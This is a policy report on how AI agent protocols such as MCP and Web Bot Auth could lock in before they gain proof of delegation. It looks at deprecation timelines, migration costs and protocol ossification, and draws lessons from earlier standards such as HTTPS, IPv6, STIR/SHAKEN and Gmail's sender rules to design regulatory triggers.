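The label lets each signature point to its own keys when two parties, such as an agent and the remote browser it uses, sign the same request. Operators have to update their own software to add the label, because the signature covers the header and would no longer match if a CDN added the label for them.

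For Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major require agents to send the current form but let CDNs accept the old one, with no end date. They write that deployments still send the old form but don't say how many. The protocol therefore has an installed base to accommodate before the IETF has approved it.

This change is much easier than the manifest proposal because CDNs and operators don't have to switch at the same time. CDNs can start accepting both forms, operators can then update when it suits them, and CDNs can eventually drop the old form. The last step is the hardest, because a CDN that drops the old form will stop recognising some honest agents that still use it. Accepting the old form is also optional, so if an operator delays, one CDN may verify its agents while another doesn't.

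### How long old features survive

The time between a feature's deprecation and its removal is the easiest measure to collect, because MCP's maintainers publish the dates:

| MCP feature | Notice before removal |
|---|---|
| Sending messages in batches | None: added in March 2025, removed in June 2025 |
| Sessions and the opening handshake | About ten weeks, ending in July 2026 |
| An older connection method, HTTP+SSE | Deprecated in March 2025 and still in the specification |
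| DCR | At least 12 months from July 2026 |

*The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) dates the release candidate to 21 May, ten weeks before the final version. The 12-month minimum comes from the deprecation policy that the maintainers adopted in the same release.

Under that policy, a proposal to retire a feature must explain how developers should migrate. The core maintainers may remove the feature 12 months or more after a release first marks it as deprecated, or they may leave it in place indefinitely. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest removal of DCR as the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. On the current schedule, that version is due in September 2027, almost two years after the maintainers first preferred CIMD.

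The policy gives regulators a minimum timetable for replacing a method. Suppose a new proof-of-delegation method misses the March 2027 release and enters the specification that September. If the maintainers use the September release to deprecate the older method it replaces, they normally can't remove that method before September 2028.

The maintainers can shorten the notice to 90 days for an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. DCR probably doesn't qualify. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but seven of them were for servers that accepted malicious return addresses. Those servers can fix the problem by restricting the addresses they accept.

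The best warning sign would be a growing gap between when the maintainers may remove a feature and when they do. HTTP+SSE will be an early test, although its earliest removal date is unclear. Under the registry, the maintainers may remove it three months after the policy became final, but the Model Context Protocol Blog promised a "year-long offramp". If HTTP+SSE is still in the specification after the March 2027 release, it will have remained there for two years after its deprecation.

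Removing a feature from the specification doesn't end its use, because SDKs can keep supporting it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* shows that the Python SDK still implements all five features that the July release retired, with a warning on each. Someone who skips several SDK updates might never see the warning. The policy raises this problem and suggests that the main SDKs support every version from at least the previous 12 months.

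### Traffic on old versions

A better measure of dependence is the share of calls that still use an old version. Each request under the July 2026 specification includes its version in a header, so a company that runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) gateway could count versions without reading the requests' contents. But the MCP project has "no shared telemetry", according to its deprecation policy, and there is no public data on each version's share of calls. The maintainers therefore have to rely on SDK developers' judgement to decide that hardly anyone uses a feature.

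If the gateway companies did share their counts, the speed of decline would matter more than any single reading. Suppose every call uses an old version at first and that version's share halves every six months. A quarter of calls will still use it after 12 months, when the maintainers could remove it, and its share will take three and a half years to fall below 1 per cent. To fall below 5 per cent within 12 months, the share would have to halve about every 12 weeks.

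An analyst measuring adoption of a new protocol version should count servers as well as calls. If one of 100 servers handles 90 per cent of calls and upgrades first, 90 per cent of calls will use the new version while the other 99 servers still depend on the old one. One of those 99 could belong to a small travel firm whose agent makes disputed bookings.

A CDN could easily publish the monthly percentage of Web Bot Auth requests that use the old form of `Signature-Agent`, because only the old form starts with a quotation mark.

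### Who has to act, and which proposals fail

| Change | Who has to act | Can they act at different times? |
|---|---|---|
| DCR to CIMD | Client developers and operators of authorization servers | Yes, while the fallback remains |
| Manifests for local servers | Every server author and client developer | Not as proposed |
| New `Signature-Agent` format | Operators that sign requests, and CDNs | Yes, if CDNs accept both forms |

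Counting these parties gives an upper limit on how hard a change is, but it is more useful to count how many must act before any of them benefits. One operator and one CDN can start using the new header even if hundreds of others wait.

Another sign of lock-in is a rising share of security or accountability proposals that fail because they would break existing software. Analysts can track this share using MCP's decision records. They should record the stated reason for each rejection separately from the disruption the proposal would have caused. The manifest proposal would count as disruptive, but not as rejected for that reason.

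A low count could be misleading, because people may stop proposing changes they expect to be rejected. MCP's design principles describe removing anything from the specification as "nearly impossible", which could discourage a newcomer from trying. Interviews with contributors would help, especially with those who dropped a proposal before submitting it.

### What a migration might cost

Suppose a breaking change takes 20 hours of work per server, at $100 an hour. Updating 10,000 servers, roughly the number of active public servers reported in December 2025, would cost 10,000 × 20 × $100, or $20 million. Updating 70,000, close to Stein's count of potential servers, would cost $140 million.

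The hours needed per server vary widely around the average of 20. The Agentic AI Foundation expected that most servers that only look things up would need modest updates for the July release, while those that depend on sessions or long-running jobs would need a broader review. If 8,000 servers need five hours each and 2,000 need 80, the average is still 20, but a fifth of the servers account for four-fifths of the hours.

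Then there is the cost of running the old and new versions side by side. Someone has to test both, fix security problems in both and work out which one caused a fault. At the Model Context Protocol maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, large companies described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt". If it takes just one hour per server each month:

| Servers | Migration | Running both for one year | Total after one year | Total after three years |
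|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20 million | $12 million | $32 million | $56 million |
| 70,000 | $140 million | $84 million | $224 million | $392 million |

After 20 months, running the old and new systems together has cost as much as the migration. A long transition is therefore expensive too, even though it feels easier to each company at the time.

These totals are rough because they leave out client software and companies' private servers, and include abandoned servers that nobody will update. They also make the obstacle look more financial than it is. Migration costs $2,000 per server, which a hotel chain can easily afford but which could perhaps end a volunteer's free project. If a company won't spend $2,000 on a clearly better protocol, it is probably because its partners haven't switched.

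### Does AI make migration cheap?

AI coding tools could make the 20-hour estimate far too high. They already help write most new MCP servers, by Stein's count, and a tool that can write a server can often update one. If the work fell to two hours per server, migrating 70,000 servers would cost $14 million.

The time AI saves depends on how much of the work is coding. If 15 of the 20 hours go on writing code and AI cuts that by 90 per cent, the total falls to 6.5 hours. If coding takes only five hours and the rest goes on testing, security review and deployment, the same cut reduces the total to 15.5 hours.

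The 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the Rust programming language was easier than a protocol change, because a single team can port its own program and keep the behaviour that users rely on. A protocol change alters the shared behaviour itself, so even a perfect rewrite at one company is useless if the company at the other end still expects the old messages.

MCP's July release shows the same difference. Four official SDKs supported the new version on the day it came out, and Cloudflare said its customers could adopt it immediately. But Anthropic, whose employees lead the project, was still rolling out support across Claude products that day. There is no public count of how many servers have moved to the new version.

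A more radical argument is that agents make many breaking changes harmless. API Evangelist (2026) discusses a suggestion that interfaces built for agents can change faster, because an agent can reason about a change much as a person copes with a redesigned website. This is plausible for the parts of a tool that the model reads, such as its name and description. If a hotel renames "arrival" to "check-in date", the assistant will probably manage.

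An agent's ability to adapt to changed formats doesn't help with signatures, tokens or version numbers. Ordinary code checks those before anything reaches the model, and it will reject a header in a format it doesn't support. This flexibility can also hide a mistake. If a hotel changes its date format from day-month to month-day, a conventional program may fail with an error, while an agent might guess and book 6 July instead of 7 June.

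### Costs that remain after the code is written

| Cost | Example for the travel firm | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The hotel's CDN must accept a new credential before the firm can rely on it | Time between the first and last major company to support a change |
| Contracts | A hotel chain's contract requires the old credential until 2029 | Renewal dates and clauses that name one scheme |
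| Reputation | A CDN has recognised the firm's address for two years | Whether that history carries over to the new identity |
| Certification | Auditors have approved the old login system | Fees and waiting times for a new approval |

Contracts can keep an old credential in use after a firm has rewritten its software. If the travel firm has three-year contracts with 300 hotels and a third come up for renewal each year, 200 of those contracts will still specify the old credential a year from now. That would be true even if AI cut the programming from a week to an hour.

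The loss of reputation from switching is harder to measure. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator keeps its history when it replaces a key, but it would lose that history if it moved to a new address or a different identity scheme. The draft also defines no way for one website to share its assessment of an agent with another, so an operator that four CDNs recognise might have to earn recognition from each one separately if it moved.

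Certification could become the largest switching cost for banks and other regulated companies, which may need a new security review even when the new code works perfectly. Regulators could reduce this cost by accepting a short supplementary review when the only change is a better credential. That would help some companies switch more than a faster coding tool would.

Starting with the next MCP release, an analyst could ask 100 companies after each release how many hours they spent updating their code and how many months they took to stop using the old version. If the hours fall from one release to the next but the months don't, AI is reducing the coding work without making the protocol easier to change.

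### When unused flexibility stops working

Existing software can fail when a protocol changes, even if the specification allows the change. Engineers call this protocol ossification. It happens when a field has always held the same value, so programmers write code that works only with that value. Firewalls, gateways and other systems between the two endpoints can also cause it by blocking unfamiliar messages.

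TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol that protects web traffic, keeps the old version number in its usual place and puts the real one in an extension. Its designers did this because some existing systems failed when they received a new version number, although the older specification described how to handle one.

RFC 9170, which Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in 2021, advises protocol designers to use their extension points regularly so that they stay usable. Real use is best, but if an extension point has none yet, software can occasionally send harmless made-up values, a practice called greasing. Systems that wrongly reject unknown values then fail early, while they are few and easy to fix.

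MCP has mechanisms for change that its developers can exercise. The July release added a field where clients and servers list optional extensions, and releasing a new version every six months should keep version changes routine. The July release also moved method and tool names into headers so that gateways can direct traffic without opening the message. But a gateway that permits only the names in use in 2026 could block a delegation feature added in 2028.

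Web Bot Auth has a similar extension point. An agent can list several addresses in `Signature-Agent`, each with a type, and a CDN must ignore any type it doesn't support. If agent operators occasionally included a meaningless type, they would soon learn which CDNs follow that rule.

A researcher could run the same kind of test on MCP before greasing is adopted. With the operators' permission, the researcher would send a harmless request to 1,000 servers, then repeat it with an unknown extension listed. If 990 servers answer the first request and 930 of those answer the second, about 6 per cent of working servers fail to handle an addition that the specification allows. A rise in that share would be a leading indicator of lock-in, because the text of the specification would still allow such additions.

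Passing the test only shows that a server ignores what it doesn't understand. That isn't enough for proof of delegation, because a hotel that ignores the proof will accept the booking with or without it. Finding out whether the field works would require at least a small pilot in which a few hotels and operators send and check real proofs.

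## Earlier network standards: late repairs and mandates

Even if a pilot with a few hotels succeeded, everyone else would still have to be persuaded to adopt proof of delegation. Earlier network standards give some idea of how long that could take. Websites took about 20 years to adopt encryption after engineers finished the standard, but for most of that time no one with much influence over websites pushed for it. Once someone did, adoption took about five years.

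Engineers knew about the internet's weaknesses while it was still small. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Morris worm of November 1988, a self-copying program that disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin showed that attackers could impersonate a trusted computer because TCP/IP had no way to verify where a message came from. Fixing this flaw at the time would have meant updating roughly 60,000 computers.

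### Encrypting the web

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone between a visitor and a website could read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the visitor has reached the right site. The IETF published the standard in 2000, but for years mainly payment pages used it, because the card industry's rules required it.

Other website owners had to buy a certificate and get through a difficult setup, while eavesdropping mostly harmed their visitors. Browsers already supported HTTPS, so a site could switch alone without losing visitors. In the model of coordinated switching, the obstacle was the expense and effort of switching, not the loss of contacts.

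Let's Encrypt removed much of that cost with free certificates and software that installs them. ISRG's *10 years* (2025), a retrospective from the non-profit that runs the service, dates the first certificate to September 2015 and the hundred-millionth to June 2017. That total includes renewals, so it overstates the number of websites. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues found in *No domain left behind* (2016) that the service was succeeding in its first year at the cheaper end of the hosting market, where the price of a certificate mattered most. Squarespace and Shopify later built Let's Encrypt into their platforms, which brought HTTPS to many site owners who had never thought about it.

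Browser makers added to the pressure on websites to encrypt. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began to warn people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Google also ranked encrypted sites very slightly higher in its search results.

Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, recorded the state of adoption in February 2017. They counted a site as using HTTPS by default if it redirected visitors who arrived over HTTP:

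| Websites tested | Offered HTTPS | Used it by default |
|---|---|---|
| 100 top sites chosen by Google, excluding its own | 54% | 44% |
| The 100 most popular sites according to Alexa, a traffic-ranking company | 87% | 23% |
| About a million sites ranked by Alexa | 40% | 10% |

The common statement that half of the most popular websites were still unencrypted by default in 2017 fits the first list. On the second list, more than three-quarters were unencrypted by default. Twenty of Alexa's top 100 were Google sites, which supported HTTPS but sent visitors through an unencrypted redirect first. The choice of list alone could therefore nearly halve the measured share of sites encrypted by default.

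Browser data on encryption also depend on how people browse. Two people might each open nine unencrypted results from the same encrypted search page. If the first opens every result in a new tab, 10 per cent of her page loads are encrypted. If the second goes back and reloads the search page between results, his figure is 50 per cent. A count of signed agent requests would be just as sensitive to whether agents reload pages or keep them open.

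### What the federal deadline added

In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to encrypt their public websites. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, new sites had to comply from launch and existing ones by 31 December 2016, starting with those that handled personal data or had heavy traffic. Agencies also had to switch on HSTS, a setting that makes browsers refuse unencrypted connections. A public dashboard showed which agencies had complied.

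*tracking the us governments progress on moving https* (2017), by 18F, a technology team inside the federal government, draws on about 18 months of roughly weekly scans of some 1,000 main government domains. HSTS adoption rose from 2 per cent of these domains to 43 per cent. Across Alexa's million sites it was still only 3 per cent in late 2016, so the order almost certainly caused most of the increase. But agencies also got technical help and regular reports on their failings, and 18F could not separate the effects of these from the effect of the deadline. Adoption jumped in the final month, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

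The order did little directly for the rest of the web. Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of Alexa's million sites offering HTTPS rose by ten percentage points, or close to 100,000 sites. That is about a hundred times the number of federal domains that 18F tracked. Free certificates and browser warnings explain the increase better than the government's example does, though the example may have persuaded some site owners.

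The web then changed quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome at 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020. After that, progress nearly stopped. Some of the remaining traffic went to home routers and company intranets, which can't easily get a trusted certificate. Many of the other sites used HTTP only for a redirect, which their owners could easily have fixed but hadn't given any attention.

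Google waited until October 2026 to make Chrome ask every user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports early data showing that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. In 2015 the same prompt would have interrupted people constantly, and they would have learned to click through it. A CDN that wants to turn away unsigned agents also has to decide how long to wait.

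### Repairs that depend on other people

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older system, IPv4, has enough for only a few billion. Engineers saw the shortage coming in the early 1990s, when about a million computers were online. The IETF published a successor, IPv6, in 1998. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that IPv6 carried 50.10 per cent of users' access to Google on 28 March 2026, the first time it had passed half.

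Other measurements are lower. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives 42 per cent, because APNIC, which allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its number of internet users. Ford's average across several sources is 43 per cent. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, notes that IPv6 makes up about 10 per cent of the traffic that networks swap at an exchange in Seattle. He attributes Google's figure to people watching YouTube. But much of what people watch does not pass through the exchange, because large video companies keep copies inside internet providers' own networks. Google's figure is a fair guide to how many people can use IPv6, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could switch IPv4 off.

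IPv6 has spread slowly because, as was clear from the start, a computer with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep supporting both. Address translation also made it tolerable to stay on IPv4, since it lets many devices share one IPv4 address. Providers that had already invested in IPv4 wanted a return on that investment. Newcomers such as Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile company, had no such investment and could build on IPv6 from the beginning. IPv6 adoption is now 72 per cent in India and 10 per cent in Spain.

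APNIC rejects the idea that slow progress makes IPv6 a failure. That is reasonable for addresses, since the old system still works. Slow progress would be a bigger problem for proof of delegation. If half of operators could still avoid providing it after 28 years, that half would probably include the operators a hotel most wanted to trace.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a web address into a number, and without signatures an attacker can forge the answer. DNSSEC adds those signatures, and the IETF published its present version in 2005. Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in single digits, even though a 2008 federal policy required US agencies to use it. Browsers never warned people about unsigned names, so a site owner who ignored DNSSEC lost no visitors.

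Domain owners also depend on someone else to make their signing keys useful. An owner can publish keys, but others can't trust them until a matching record appears one level up, for example in the directory for all `.com` names. *Mind the Gap* (2025) cites an older survey of 3.9 million domains in which 268,061 had keys but only 203,395 had the matching record. At least 64,000 domains, about a quarter of those with keys, therefore got no protection from them. An operator that attaches proof of delegation to bookings would likewise get no benefit if hotels didn't check it, so an analyst should count the proofs that hotels check as well as those that operators send.

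A weakness in the Border Gateway Protocol let a Pakistani provider take YouTube offline in 2008. The repair, RPKI, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the statement. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) dates RPKI's core specification to 2012, and Bucknall and colleagues write that coverage has only recently reached 50 per cent.

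Coverage figures can overstate protection. If half of all address blocks have a signed authorisation and half of all networks reject announcements that conflict with one, a false announcement fails at a randomly chosen network only a quarter of the time. Raw counts are even less informative. *pqRPKI* (2026) found 319,186 signed authorisations on 13 August 2025, but one authorisation can cover a single small block or several large ones.

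### Caller ID in the United States

Telephone networks let callers display a false number, which helps fraudsters make automated calls (robocalls) that seem to come from a local business or bank. Phone companies developed a voluntary remedy called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs the call and states how well it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. The recipient's phone company checks the signature.

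Congress made this compulsory in the TRACED Act of December 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for the large companies and gave many smaller ones more time. Eighteen months from law to deadline was very fast for a network repair.

The mandate didn't stop robocalls. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that they increased afterward and reached a record 5.5 billion in October 2022. The "record" is doubtful, because YouMail, a call-blocking company, had counted about 5.7 billion in October 2019, before the law. Still, robocalls did not clearly fall, and many now carried valid signatures, which made them look more legitimate. The paper proposes a rival system, which is a reason to stress the failure, but other researchers describe the same weaknesses.

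*Robocalls* (2026) relays two explanations: the system can't fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross older phone circuits, and robocallers have adapted to both gaps. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that the signature travels only over internet-based links, so a single older link on the route removes it. If each of a call's three links has an 80 per cent chance of being internet-based, the signature survives about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent). Proof of delegation passed from an assistant to a travel firm to a hotel would have the same problem.

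The FCC knew about the older circuits and required companies that used them either to upgrade or to work on another solution, but it didn't specify what that solution should be. It was still trying to close this gap in 2025, when it published a fact sheet that *CallShield* (2026) cites.

*Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) warned, almost a year before the deadline, that the system might not work well if most scammers operated abroad or didn't need a false number. The share of illegal calls coming from foreign or older networks would therefore have been a better early indicator than the number of companies ready to sign calls.

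The mandate was of some use, since a signature helps investigators find the company that let a call into the network. But compliance depended on whether companies signed calls, not on whether people received fewer unwanted ones, which was what the public cared about. Similarly, if a rule required every agent to sign its requests, all of them could comply without any drop in disputed bookings.

### One plug for every phone

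In 2009 the European Union had about 30 types of phone charger. The European Commission persuaded the main phone makers to sign a voluntary agreement to use the micro-USB connector, and within a few years most of the 30 types had gone. But the agreement let a company comply by offering an adapter, so Apple could keep its own connector. In 2018, according to a study for the Commission, 21 per cent of the chargers sold with phones in the EU still used Apple's Lightning connector.

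The agreement lapsed in 2014, and the Commission failed to negotiate a satisfactory replacement. It proposed a directive in September 2021, which the EU adopted in November 2022. Phones had to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024, and laptops from 28 April 2026. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C in September 2023, over a year before it had to.

The legal deadline came 15 years after the voluntary agreement, but acting sooner carried its own risk. USB-C didn't exist in 2009, so a directive that year would probably have named micro-USB, and phone makers might then have needed a change in the law before they could move to a better connector. The directive avoids some of this risk by letting the Commission update the required standard without a whole new law. The adapter clause was the early sign that voluntary action would fall short, because it let the company with the most to lose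 join the agreement without changing its phones.

### Gmail's rules for bulk email

Email has the same weakness as the telephone, because a sender can put a false address on a message. Three standards help with this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the address the reader sees, and tells the receiving service what to do if it doesn't.

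Without a mandate, domain owners adopted SPF and DMARC slowly. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that in October 2017, 45 per cent of the million most popular domains had a valid SPF record, up from 40 per cent in 2015, and 4.6 per cent had a valid DMARC record. Only 0.6 per cent were configured to have receivers reject messages that failed. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5 per cent of over 12 million domains.

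Some of the delay was sensible. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), which drew on email administrators' reasons for delaying, found that forwarding a message can break SPF and that mailing lists which edit messages break DKIM. An administrator who turned on strict checks risked losing legitimate mail, while the benefit went mostly to people who would otherwise have received forged messages.

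In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to use all three standards from February 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as anyone who sent more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. It first returned temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant mail, then began rejecting some of it in April and later increased the share it rejected. Senders had to publish a DMARC record but could use it to request that receivers take no action, which made the first step easy.

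Google later reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer in 2024. Nobody outside the company can check these figures. They count unauthenticated mail rather than fraud, and a criminal can authenticate a domain he has registered himself. Even so, two companies did more to spread authentication in a year than persuasion had in the previous ten.

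Google's rules for Gmail senders are the closest precedent for what a CDN could do to unsigned agents. A company that wants to reach Gmail users has to meet Google's terms, just as an agent operator has to satisfy the CDN in front of a hotel's website. The 5,000-message threshold is worth copying because it exempted most small senders from the stricter rules. A CDN could likewise require signatures only from operators that send heavy traffic.

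### Governments back the wrong protocol

On 1 January 1983, the managers of ARPANET, the US military's research network, permanently disabled its old protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. They could do this because the network had only a few hundred computers and a single owner.

Governments then tried to make everyone use OSI, the official international alternative to TCP/IP. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network products, and the European Community had a similar purchasing rule. The American rule covered only purchases, so an agency could buy software that supported OSI and keep running TCP/IP. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

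OSI's backers wrote the standard before there was working software to test it. Bucknall and colleagues explain that committees had to reconcile so many competing interests that the specifications became enormous, which made it hard for different companies' products to work together. The IETF expected a proposal to come with a working implementation. In the late 1980s, a count of independent products that exchanged messages successfully would have been far higher for TCP/IP than for OSI. Governments could apply the same test to any proposed delegation format before writing it into a contract.

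### How long each change took

| Standard | How widespread the problem was when people recognised it | Who acted, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The web was a few years old | Let's Encrypt and browser makers, with free certificates and warnings | Near-universal use 20 years after the standard |
| IPv6 | About a million computers online | Newer networks and content companies, by choice | About half of Google's users after 28 years |
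| DNSSEC | Every domain name | US agencies, under a federal policy | Single digits after 21 years |
| RPKI | Every large network | Network operators, mostly by choice | About half coverage after some 14 years |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Nearly every telephone | Congress and the FCC, by law | First deadline in 18 months, no clear fall in robocalls |
| Common charger | About 30 charger types | The EU, by agreement and then by law | 15 years |
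| Email authentication | Nearly every email address | Google and Yahoo, by refusing mail | Large change within a year of enforcement |
| OSI | Many incompatible networks | Governments, through purchasing rules | Dropped after about five years |

The best early predictor in these cases is whether the first adopter benefits before others adopt. A website that switched to HTTPS protected its own visitors the same day, so lowering the price was enough to spur adoption. A network that publishes RPKI statements gets little protection until other networks check them. By this test, signing web requests is fairly promising, since one operator and one CDN can benefit without wider adoption. Delegation across companies looks more like DNSSEC, where early adopters gain little until others adopt it too.

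The late interventions that worked changed what happened to people who did nothing. Website platforms turned on encryption for their customers, browsers warned visitors away from sites without it, and Gmail refused mail from bulk senders that ignored its rules. Legal mandates worked best where the government could easily check the result and the companies or agencies covered could make the change on their own. The mandates for federal websites and phone chargers met both conditions. Call signing didn't fully meet the second, because phone companies could sign their own calls but couldn't replace other companies' old circuits.

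### Where agents are different

The US government paid for the early internet, so in 1983 it could order every user to switch. Companies pay for agent protocols and may treat them as commercial assets, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and no public body can switch off an old version of MCP. But the companies that control the main assistants can update them for millions of people in a week, which nobody could do for the routers and phone exchanges of the 1990s.

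The 28 years of IPv6 are therefore a poor forecast for agents. Agent software changes much faster, but its installed base also grows much faster. MCP's downloads have been doubling about every four months. If a law gave agent developers the same 18 months to prepare that American phone companies had, and that growth continued, downloads would grow about 23-fold before the deadline. Downloads overstate the number of users, but even a fraction of that growth would leave far more software to repair at the deadline than when the law passed.

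A few large companies control agent protocols, whereas DNSSEC and RPKI need thousands of organisations to act. Agent protocols are therefore closer to the cases of Gmail and the phone makers. Apple's use of its own connector shows how long one such company can resist a common standard.

Another difference is that badly designed protocols used to harm people and ordinary programs, whose weaknesses change slowly. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers update AI models every few months, so the next model might include a protection that the protocol doesn't provide, and it might also be fooled in a new way. This makes it harder to predict how much a given repair would achieve.

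Every successful repair began with a finished standard. HTTPS had been ready for 15 years when Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate, and DMARC had been available for more than a decade when Google began to require it. The most important difference for the Lisbon booking is that no finished standard exists for delegation across companies, so a browser maker, CDN or government could not yet mandate one.

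## Turning indicators into a trigger for mandatory rules

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a regulatory step. Governments can choose a trigger now and draft a rule before the condition is met, even without a finished format for delegation.

### The parts of a trigger

Here is an invented trigger for agents that make bookings and purchases:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of 1,000 booking and payment websites that make agents use a credential with no place for proof of delegation |
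| Threshold | 11 per cent |
| Data source | A university sends test agents to the sites every three months, without notice |
| Authority | A named regulator, which must start the rule within 60 days or publish its reasons for refusing |
| Obligation | An operator must be able to show a hotel or shop what its user authorised, in any format that at least two independent products can check |
| Expiry | The rule ends after four years unless the regulator renews it |

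The metric is a share of a fixed sample because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas MCP's downloads have no known ceiling. The data come from a university because a CDN that reported its own figure could change the result by changing a definition.

The 60-day limit prevents a regulator from waiting indefinitely for better data. Requiring two independent products reduces the risk of repeating what happened with OSI, a set of networking standards that governments mandated before working products were widely available.

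An expiry date discourages businesses from investing in compliance. A hotel, for example, will hesitate to buy software for a rule that may end in four years, so the regulator should decide whether to renew the rule at least a year before it expires.

### How early the trigger has to fire

The threshold depends mainly on how long the rule takes to arrive. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which here means the share of websites that require the credential divided by the share that don't. On a logistic curve, the odds double at regular intervals. If they double every D months and the rule takes L months to take effect:

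odds at the trigger = odds at closure / 2^(L/D)

Suppose the odds that a website requires the credential double every six months, and the design window closes when half of websites require it (odds of 1). The odds would double four times during the two years it takes to pass a law, so the process has to start by the time they reach 1/16, or about 6 per cent adoption. A pre-drafted rule that takes one year can start as late as odds of 1/4, or 20 per cent adoption.

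| Time until the rule takes effect | Odds double every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 18 months | 4% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 6% | 20% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 1.5% | 11% |

The hypothetical trigger is set at 11 per cent because the rule takes a year, and the testing, publication and decision could take another six months. The 50 per cent closing point is also a guess. If the window closes at 30 per cent instead, the threshold for a one-year rule falls from 20 per cent to about 10.

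A trigger is nearly useless if the rule takes a long time to come into force afterwards. In a sample of 1,000 websites, 1.5 per cent adoption is 15 sites, which could all belong to one hotel chain. Drafting the rule in advance therefore helps more than measuring adoption more precisely.

Actual lead times vary a lot. On 16 April 2026, New York's Senate printed a bill to make web crawlers identify themselves to news sites. PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026) reports that the Assembly version passed on 5 June, less than four weeks after it was introduced. But the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature on 13 October, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*. It would take effect 90 days after becoming law, so if she signed it on the last day of 2026, it would take effect just under a year after the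 Senate printed it.

Congress is slower. Senators introduced the AI Labeling Act in 2023 and had to reintroduce it in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's 2019 bill to open up large social media platforms never became law either.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

Waiting for certainty means acting too late, so a regulator also needs a rule for acting on a probability. It should act when:

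probability of closure > cost of acting early / (cost of acting early + cost of acting late)

"Closure" here means that the window closes before a rule started at the next opportunity could take effect. The loss from acting early is the harm to society if the regulator acts when the window would have stayed open anyway. The loss from acting late is the harm to society if the regulator waits and the window closes.

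If acting when closure would not have happened causes a loss of 1, and waiting when it does happen causes a loss of 4, the regulator should act when the probability of closure is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If it thinks closure is 30 per cent likely, it should act, because waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, while acting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. This 20 per cent is a probability and is unrelated to the 20 per cent adoption threshold for a one-year rule.

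The costs are hard to estimate. Earlier, this report gave rough migration figures of $20 million for 10,000 MCP servers and $140 million for 70,000. Using these as the costs of acting early and late would lower the threshold to 12.5 per cent. But they leave out the harm from disputes that nobody can resolve, which would lower the threshold further, and the harm from mandating a bad design, which would raise it. A regulator should publish its estimates so that others can challenge them.

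### Automatic triggers and scheduled reviews

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses something close to an automatic trigger. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if one of its main services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the past three years. The company must also have at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion. Once the company reports that it has met these thresholds, the European Commission has 45 working days to designate it. The company then has six months to comply.

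Including the two months the company has to report, that takes about ten months, which would allow a threshold of about 24 per cent in the six-month column. But the law itself took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in December 2020 to March 2024, when the first gatekeepers had to comply.

The DMA's thresholds determine which companies must follow an existing law, whereas a lock-in trigger has to determine when a rule starts. The three-year requirement would also be far too slow for agent protocols, since MCP is only two years old. The DMA's presumption is the part worth copying. A company can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper even if it meets the thresholds, and the Commission can designate one that falls short of them, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system in 2024.

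AI companies have tried a voluntary version, known as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the basic form: if an AI model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must have certain protections in place. This lets people who disagree about whether the danger is close still agree on what to do if it arrives. People who disagree about whether MCP is locking in could make the same kind of agreement. The weakness is that the company usually tests its own model and decides whether the model has met the condition.

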